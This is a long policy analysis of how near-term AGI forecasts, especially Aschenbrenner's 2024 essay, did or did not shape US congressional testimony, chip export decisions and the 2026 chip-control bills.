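Three of the 2026 documents recommended very similar policies for different reasons. Anthropic in May, the letter's signatories in June and the Institute for Progress later in the year all wanted Washington to stop smuggling, limit remote access to chips, tighten controls on chipmaking machines and deter distillation. Anthropic and the institute expected AI to transform research or the world by about 2028. The signatories' argument depended only on the belief that China's military and police would use better AI.

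The letter also had close ties to FDD, which had published the 2027 forecast. Five of the 22 signatories worked for FDD or its advocacy arm, FDD Action, and Pottinger was chairman of FDD's China programme when he wrote with Amodei. FDD's staff knew the argument that AGI would arrive early, or could easily have found it, but the letter did not use it. Some signatories may still have expected AGI soon. They had good reason to use only arguments that everyone could accept, because so many organisations were involved and they had to persuade lawmakers of both parties.

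## Use of the argument in Congress

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The recommendation appeared in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the government's highest priority, so that suppliers had to fill its orders first.

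The commissioners gave no date for AGI. They defined it as AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Aschenbrenner treated these as two stages, AGI and superintelligence. Anyone planning a national project would need to know which stage the commissioners meant, because years might separate the two.

The proposal also left out the security measures that Aschenbrenner wanted from a government project. The commission's specific requests were about money and supplies, and none of the chapter's recommendations dealt with security at AI laboratories or chip export controls.

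### Who pressed for the project

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He argued that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to move first. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there would be risks to confront along the way.

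Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made a stronger claim, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024).

Some people in the AI safety movement blamed Aschenbrenner when the recommendation came out, but they offered no evidence of a link. Kuiken did not mention him in the published interview. The chapter's notes on semiconductors, about 60 in all, cite news reports, think tanks and consultancies but not the essay. The commissioners also drew on a hearing, published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in the U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), that Helberg chaired with Michael Wessel four months before the essay appeared. The timing of the recommendation and its comparison with the Manhattan Project make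 some influence plausible. But the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large government technology programme, and Kuiken made a similar comparison with the Apollo programme.

### The evidence that China was racing

The commissioners mentioned AGI only when recommending that the United States build it. In China, they documented a large and ambitious AI industry. The Chinese government had set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 might have reached $197.5 billion, and about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. China's armed forces were buying AI for drones, reconnaissance and logistics, although the main data on these purchases covered only 119 contracts from 2020.

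Some of the chapter's evidence suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the Chinese government was not racing to build AGI. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones. Baidu's chief executive had complained that China had too many language models, that they wasted computing power, and that few people could say what they were good for. Chinese regulators required each developer to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model would refuse to answer.

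Critics compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. They also found mistakes that a technical reader should have caught. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. These mistakes have little bearing on whether AGI is near, but they are a good reason not to treat the commission as a technical authority on it.

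Kuiken's case did not depend on Helberg's claim, because if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, the United States has a reason to hurry whether or not China is trying to build it. Kuiken also thought Washington should always expect China to surprise it. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1, he said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," according to The Washington Times (2025). Aschenbrenner had likewise wanted Washington to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. Such assumptions may be sensible for planning, but they can't serve as evidence, because failing to find a Chinese AGI programme would never count against them.

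Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news about DeepSeek had come at a helpful time because the new administration was considering tighter export controls on chips. He based his argument on progress that was already visible and did not rely on a forecast of AGI.

The commissioners themselves had said they expected the chip rules to help the United States keep its lead in computing power, but thought the rules had also pushed China's chip industry to develop faster. They warned that Chinese companies could get around the rules by renting chips through cloud services, which no American law restricted as broadly as the export rules restricted hardware. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips.

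### A short timeline used to argue for regulation

William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 that AGI might plausibly arrive in as little as three years, which would mean 2027. He wanted domestic regulation, including outside testing of AI systems and protection for employees who report dangers, but did not use the forecast to call for chip controls.

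Saunders shared Aschenbrenner's worry about security. He told senators that for long periods, hundreds of engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. But he saw the companies themselves as the main danger, while Aschenbrenner saw China that way, so a senator who accepted the 2027 date from both men would still have had to decide which of them was right about the danger.

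### The House China committee, June 2025

The House select committee on competition with China discussed AGI directly at a hearing on 25 June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his company's forecast that transformative AI could arrive in late 2026 or 2027. He asked Congress to strengthen chip controls and support federal testing of AI models. His testimony is the clearest case of an insider giving Congress a date for AGI and using it to argue for chip controls. Anthropic had already made the same argument to the White House and the Commerce Department that spring, so his testimony is not evidence that the argument came from Aschenbrenner.

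Members who spoke about AGI worried about losing control of it at least as much as they worried about China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that no company, American or Chinese, should release an AI system until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI safety bill. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of it. Both spoke in a committee focused on competition with China, but their concerns are at least as good a reason for rules on American companies, or for talks with Beijing, as for chip controls.

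### The argument over selling Nvidia's chips

By the following winter, the main question was whether to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China, and witnesses said less about AGI.

Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had used a 2027 forecast to explain the diffusion rule, cited a slower one when he testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected AI with all human cognitive abilities "maybe in the next five to 10 years". Allen used the forecast to help explain why five American companies would probably spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, compared with an inflation-adjusted $326 billion for the whole Apollo programme.

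Allen based his case for controls on the history of the chip industry. Huawei launched its first 7-nanometre AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one. In 2020, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chip manufacturer, TSMC. Allen thought that without the later controls on AI chips, China might well have built the first cluster of a million chips.

Allen also answered the objection that export controls drive China to make its own chips. China had come to dominate solar panels without any American export controls on the equipment for making them. The Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its operations in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. Allen accepted that American action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 had strengthened China's desire for self-reliance, but he argued that wanting to make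 advanced chips is different from being able to.

Allen considered the limits on chipmaking machines the most important controls. Although he did not make the connection himself, this view fits a forecast of five to ten years much better than a forecast of two, because limits on machines take years to affect AI.

Matt Pottinger testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026. In his testimony, published as FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he referred to "transformational capabilities" that were beginning to emerge, but did not repeat the forecast for 2027 that he and Amodei had made a year earlier. He did mention 2027, but as the year by which the best American chips would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, up from five times.

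Pottinger argued mainly from military use. He said Nvidia's H200 would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare, and he compared the sale to handing over the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He also worried that Chinese AI companies would take business from American ones. To show that chips were China's bottleneck, he quoted an Alibaba scientist who saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Pottinger may still have expected AGI soon, but his military argument to lawmakers would hold even if AGI were decades away.

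At the same hearing Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, opened by reading aloud the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which already committed the government to denying adversaries advanced computing power. Cass blamed the change of course on executives who put short-term profit ahead of the national interest, and singled out Jensen Huang. He added that Nvidia had sold out of chips and that memory and packaging were scarce, so sales to China would leave fewer chips for American customers. None of these arguments depended on a view about AGI.

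### Self-improving AI and China's loopholes

Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, brought back the idea of a decisive lead, without giving a date, when he testified to the House China committee on 16 April 2026. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Alperovitch (2026) told members that AI systems would at some point begin to speed up their own improvement meaningfully, and that the first country to cross this threshold would have a "compounding advantage that may never be closed". This is very close to Aschenbrenner's argument about the intelligence explosion, but it takes up one paragraph of a seven-page statement.

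Some of the measures Alperovitch wanted could work within months. He asked for an end to all licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, identity checks on cloud customers, and technology that reports a chip's location. His proposals to restrict older lithography machines and put tariffs on products containing China's basic chips, the kind found in cars and appliances, would take much longer. If self-improving AI were a year away, these proposals would come too late to matter. They make sense in a contest that lasts a decade or more, and China's hold on basic chips would be a problem even if AI stopped improving.

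Alperovitch also differed from Aschenbrenner, who had thought algorithmic secrets mattered more than chips. "It all comes down to compute," Alperovitch wrote. Yet he asked for the FBI to go after distillation, which lets a developer gain abilities with less compute. If distillation works as well as he feared, compute can't be the only constraint that matters.

In a report published that month, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that China could not build a competitive AI industry without foreign machines, chips, memory and models, and that Washington was failing to use this advantage. The committee divided the problem into what China could buy and what it had to steal. The report did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

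Much of the committee's evidence concerned legal purchases. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the large foreign makers of chipmaking equipment. It accounted for 70% of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the older type of lithography equipment, in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a cloud company in Malaysia, an arrangement that the rules on exports to China did not prevent. The committee linked commercial AI to the military through China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces absorb technology from private companies.

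The House committee most concerned with China cited the commission's 2024 chapter on emerging technologies, but only to support a point about Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia's software. It did not take up the commission's leading recommendation, an AGI project.

The committee repeated an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. This was probably much too low, as Epoch AI's later figure was four times as high. The committee had reason to doubt the estimate, since it also described how Huawei had obtained processor dies from TSMC through another company.

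### Mythos and the hearing of June 2026

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who had handled technology policy on the National Security Council, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) described an existing AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, as a warning of how powerful AI-assisted hacking could become, and he expected similar shocks in biology. He did not use the term AGI or give a date for it.

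Mythos is better evidence of danger than a forecast, because people can examine what it does. It is less useful in the debate over chips, because an American company built it and its abilities alone do not show how much a chip shortage would delay a Chinese equivalent. Feith used Mythos partly to answer people who saw a contradiction between light regulation at home and strict controls abroad. He relied on China's shortage of computing power, which executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged, to make the connection to chips.

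He described two other dangers that did not require AGI. One was "personalized warfare", such as Israel's strikes on dozens of individual Iranian leaders in June 2025. The other was a state that could use voice recordings, purchases and medical records to track and coerce each of its citizens.

Feith quoted Vladimir Putin in a footnote to show how much was at stake. Putin had said in 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". A witness could therefore easily find the idea of a decisive lead in other sources.

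Feith also described a loophole that Washington had apparently opened by accident. The Biden administration had moved its limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad into the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 but did not formally replace. Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, until the Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

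### The other grounds for controls

| Source | Forecast about AI | Main grounds for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, December 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years, quoted to explain spending | China's lag in chips and chipmaking machines |
| Pottinger for FDD, January 2026 | "Transformational capabilities" emerging | Military use; commercial competition |
| Cass, January 2026 | None | Military strength; scarce chips |
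| Alperovitch, April 2026 | Self-improving AI, no date | Compute as the key to the race; smuggling; distillation |
| House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2026 | None | Dependence on imports; cloud access; smuggling; distillation |
| Feith, June 2026 | More shocks like Mythos | Warfare and repression; smuggling; distillation |

Witnesses used the space race in two ways. Allen compared the size and importance of the two efforts. Alperovitch and Feith said that the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. Their argument depends only on AI chips being as important now as rockets were then, and does not require a finish line or a date. But the comparison is an odd one for their purpose, because the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit with its own rockets, and an American refusal to sell would have done little to hold it back. China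 is short of advanced chips, so the case for withholding them is stronger than the comparison suggests.

Feith took chip smuggling as a sign that the controls were "biting", but also warned that it might undermine them. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The range was wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both of his claims can be true, since controls can leave China short of chips even if many are smuggled in. Either way, the remedy is better enforcement, and the argument for it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

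A ban on chip sales doesn't stop anyone from distilling an American model through a false account, so witnesses who raised distillation asked for investigations, penalties or shared warnings about attackers. The subject did more to strengthen their general claim that China was taking American technology than to strengthen the case for any particular limit on chips.

### How far the 2027 date travelled

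Neither Aschenbrenner's name nor his essay's title appears in the written statements of Allen, Pottinger, Alperovitch and Feith, in Cass's opening statement, or in the House committee's April 2026 report. Prepared texts don't show what members had read or asked aloud, so people in Congress may have read the essay without citing it.

In Congress, the 2027 date came from people who had worked at AI companies. Saunders used it to argue for regulation, and Clark for both chip controls and testing. Allen and Pottinger had relied on the date in January 2025 but left it out when they testified about a year later. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda took AGI seriously, but their concern was how to control it, so their remarks do not show that the 2027 argument was winning support for chip limits.

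None of the witnesses explained why the 2027 date disappeared from testimony. One likely reason is that once the administration had decided to allow sales of the H20 and then the H200, opponents could argue about particular chips, buyers and criminal cases. Claims about these are easier to defend under questioning than a forecast. The date was also becoming awkward because most of these witnesses wanted tighter limits on chipmaking machines, and in 2026 a lawmaker who expected AGI the next year could fairly have asked how those limits could help in time.

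## What Washington decided, and how much the essays explain

The Biden administration made its last big decision on chips in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its diffusion rule set conditions on sales of advanced chips to most of the world, to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to get chips they could not buy directly. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May and mostly loosened controls for the rest of the year. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an independent scorecard of the 2024 essay, lists this loosening among the events that went against Aschenbrenner's expectations.

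### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the new administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. By July it had decided to allow the sales. In December it said it would also permit sales of two far more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and collect a 25% tariff on them. Khawam noted that Washington had long refused to negotiate over national security controls, whereas the new administration used them as a tool of trade policy.

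The Commerce Department put the December decision into effect in January. Officials would now review licence applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the chips from the military, and shipments of each chip could not exceed half its American sales. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubted that anyone could verify such promises. Once the chips are in China, buyers can redirect them, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the armed forces.

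Trade under the rule was unsteady because both governments used their approvals as leverage. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

The administration also closed some gaps in 2026. In May it said that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed licences to buy Blackwell chips, and in November it issued a rule on remote access to chips.

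### Chips for the Gulf

The administration went most clearly against the essay in the Gulf, where Aschenbrenner had given specific advice. He wanted American companies to build their largest clusters in the United States, and he asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" In November 2025 the administration authorised the sale of 70,000 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell products, to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Humain has installed its first 18,000. A separate site, Stargate UAE, is meant to reach 5 gigawatts eventually.

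These sales make sense to officials who, like Sacks, see the contest with China mainly as a competition for customers. The sales also put expensive hardware within reach of Iranian missiles. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts. The attacks support Aschenbrenner's warning about where data centres are built, though Iran was retaliating in a regional war, not trying to stop an American bid for superintelligence.

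### How the three bills work

Congress responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

That version divided chips into two groups. For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another country of concern. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the sale. The department would have to refuse licences for anything more powerful, including Nvidia's top Blackwells. It would also have to refuse them for many less powerful chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another H20 to fit just under the limit.

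Mast's committee borrowed the notification procedure from the law on arms sales. A president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, but none has ultimately stopped a sale. Khawam pointed out that lawmakers influence arms sales mostly through confidential talks before the formal notice. The chip bill might give them similar influence if the Commerce Department also held such talks.

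Two other bills deal with smuggling and with the machines that make chips. By early December 2026 the main provisions of the three were as follows:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to try to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |
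| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls |

Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission.

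The AI OVERWATCH Act had also become easier for the White House to accept. The January version would have cancelled existing licences for the covered chips and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an assault on the president's authority. In July Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, presented the Senate version as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That version would write the existing ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months and leave sales of chips like the H200 possible. The biggest changes for Nvidia and its Chinese customers would therefore come from the rules on tracking, foreign data centres and machines.

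If the ban takes effect around the turn of the year, it will last until at least the middle of 2028, which covers the period when Aschenbrenner expected AGI. Banks's summary does not connect the ban to that forecast. The MATCH Act also fits poorly with a 2027 deadline, because limits on machines work slowly.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the route to the defence bill

Banks had tried a different approach in 2025 with his GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Banks later told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

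Just before the January committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days. Two of the posts contained the same typo. The publication Model Republic documented the pattern and linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm, but did not identify who had paid. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

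In July senators prepared to put all three bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese embassy objected that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD then asked the White House to get the chip provisions removed or weakened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

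Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip provisions needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as the first time he had signalled support for the bills. According to Faisal, Bloomberg reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that the final text could appear within days. None of the three bills was law yet, and Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them without delay in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

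### The Nvidia affair of November 2026

Nvidia was the bills' most prominent opponent. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

Nvidia's board brought Huang back after 11 days. Trump had lobbied for his return and said the government had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). The government blacklisted Megaspeed the same week Huang returned.

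Much about the Megaspeed case remains unproven. Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedures, and Nvidia denies allowing anyone to evade the controls.

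Huang answered questions from House members in private on 1 December. After 11 hours he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Lawmakers accused him of "willful blindness", which became the title of Schifrin's PBS report (2026). Nvidia had just said it would make companies that rent out its chips abroad use software that can track the chips, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require. At the Senate hearing two days later, Banks asked Huang why he now said he supported a bill that Nvidia had fought.

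The affair helped the bills. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on 12 November as saying he saw a growing consensus in Congress for limits. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had made much the same forecast two days earlier. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute made the point in the title of *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026).

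The scandal cannot explain why the bills exist, because Mast's committee had voted ten months earlier and senators had decided in July to use the defence bill to pass the measures. The scandal did make the bills harder to oppose in the final weeks, the stage at which lobbying had killed Banks's earlier bill the year before.

### What the sponsors gave as their reasons

Banks said that the United States was in an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party and that the winner would "determine the future of global military superiority". According to his summary, the bill would have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The summary does not mention AGI, superintelligence or when anyone might win. Mast complained that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

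Scott came closer to Aschenbrenner's language when he opened the December hearing, saying "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He gave no date in that statement, and his specific complaints were about smuggling, foreign intermediaries and remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a supporter of all three bills, also wanted to rein in AI development at home. She argued for chip controls by saying that nobody she had met, in either party, thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against Americans.

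Voters gave the sponsors reason to keep making the military argument. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell abroad. Banks told an audience that over 60% opposed sending China the best chips, but on the survey question closest to that claim, 57% supported strict limits and 36% opposed them.

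### Whether the government has taken over frontier AI

Aschenbrenner made his boldest forecast about Washington in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that officials would begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that one would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He said he was mainly describing what would happen, though he also thought such a project was necessary. He thought it was insane to suppose that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

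Aschenbrenner insisted in the chapter that the government would be in charge of the project, but he was flexible about its form. He wrote that it need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the government. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* goes further than he did, treating the chapter as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history.

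| What Aschenbrenner expected | The record so far |
|---|---|
| The leading laboratories merge, more or less voluntarily | They remain competing companies |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | It has not; OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a private investment of $500 billion over four years |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of this |
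| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | The administration has preferred bilateral deals |
| The government takes command, perhaps through defence contracts | It buys from the companies but does not run them |

The Genesis Mission resembles the forecast mostly in its language. Trump's executive order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but it directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI to speed up science. It did not bring the companies that build frontier models under government control.

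Defence contracts are a better match for Aschenbrenner's looser version of The Project. Anthropic signed one worth $200 million, and Claude became the first AI model authorised for classified networks. But $200 million is one five-thousandth of a trillion dollars, and a company that sells software to the Pentagon is still free to decide what it builds next. If such contracts counted as The Project, the forecast would be so easy to satisfy that it would not be worth making.

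The government has shown more interest in controlling the laboratories than these contracts suggest. During a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. But threatening one company over a contract is a much smaller step than planning to merge the laboratories.

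Officials also began informally approving frontier models after Anthropic's Mythos. This gives them some influence over what companies release, but it is closer to the licensing schemes that Aschenbrenner dismissed as a "category error" than to the project he expected. A similarly modest bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

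The forecast has not failed yet, because its window runs until the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy. He noted that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt at first produced only a committee and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research, and that the full atomic effort did not begin until December 1941. Two years without a government project would therefore not surprise him. This makes the forecast almost impossible to test before its deadline, so a better test is whether the events he expected to trigger the project have done so.

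He named two, the first being a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that could hack critical systems. Mythos came close to that, and informal approval followed. The second was the discovery that China had infiltrated the laboratories, after which he expected every member of Congress to have "a strong opinion". The spy scandal of 2026 involved a chip company instead. Members of Congress did form strong opinions, but they pushed for limits on exports.

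*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also objects to the whole comparison with the atomic bomb. Governments could control nuclear weapons because making them takes uranium or plutonium, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them endlessly. The nearest equivalent of uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which is scarce and hard to make. That is a good argument for chip controls, but Aschenbrenner did not make it. He thought China could manage with its own chips.

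### Weighing the causes

Washington began restricting chips in 2022, before the essay was published, so the essay can't explain why the policy exists. It could have influenced later decisions. Strong evidence of that would be an official who drafted a rule citing the essay in a memo or later describing its influence, a lawmaker changing position after reading it, or a policy containing an idea so distinctive that it could hardly have come from anywhere else. Similar language from advocates, or proof that officials had read the essay, would be much weaker evidence.

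No public document or testimony of the first two kinds is known. The December 2024 controls on memory chips, which match a footnote in the essay, come closest to the third, but China's dependence on foreign memory was already public knowledge. The idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence is even less distinctive. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years.

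Of the decisions on where chips could go, the diffusion rule is the one Aschenbrenner's essay is most likely to have influenced. The Biden administration issued the rule seven months after the essay appeared, and it would have restrained the kind of building in the Gulf that he opposed. But when Gregory Allen of CSIS linked the rule to a near date for AGI, he relied on forecasts from Amodei and Altman. Even if the essay did contribute, the rule lasted only four months.

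The decisions that followed show that the essay did not control policy. They are weaker evidence that nobody in the White House took it seriously, because Aschenbrenner never asked in it for tighter limits on processors. A reader who believed his claim that China's 7-nanometre chips were good enough might have worried little about the H20. His advice to "use every GPU we can find" is hard to reconcile with selling H200s to China, but it was meant for a government project that does not exist.

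A fairer test of the essay's influence is whether Washington followed Aschenbrenner's firmest advice. He wanted military-grade security at the laboratories, the largest clusters on American soil and a government project to run them. Washington has done little about laboratory security, approved large chip sales to the Gulf and left the laboratories in private hands. Congress has come closest to passing major new laws on chip exports, the subject on which he offered the least advice. If the essay had been a main cause of American policy, one would expect the most action where his advice was firmest.

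Causes other than the essays explain the bills well. The H200 decision gave members of both parties something specific to oppose, and reports of smuggling and rented chips gave them loopholes to close. Some members also resented Nvidia's lobbying, and the November scandal made the company's case harder to defend. AI kept improving throughout, which probably made lawmakers more willing to treat chips like weapons, whether or not they had read anything about AGI.

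The essay may still have strengthened the belief in Washington that AI is a race, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Amodei, DeepSeek and the AI companies' own advertising. Stronger evidence would most likely come from the Biden administration's internal papers on the memory controls and the diffusion rule, the two chip decisions that best match Aschenbrenner's essay in timing and content.
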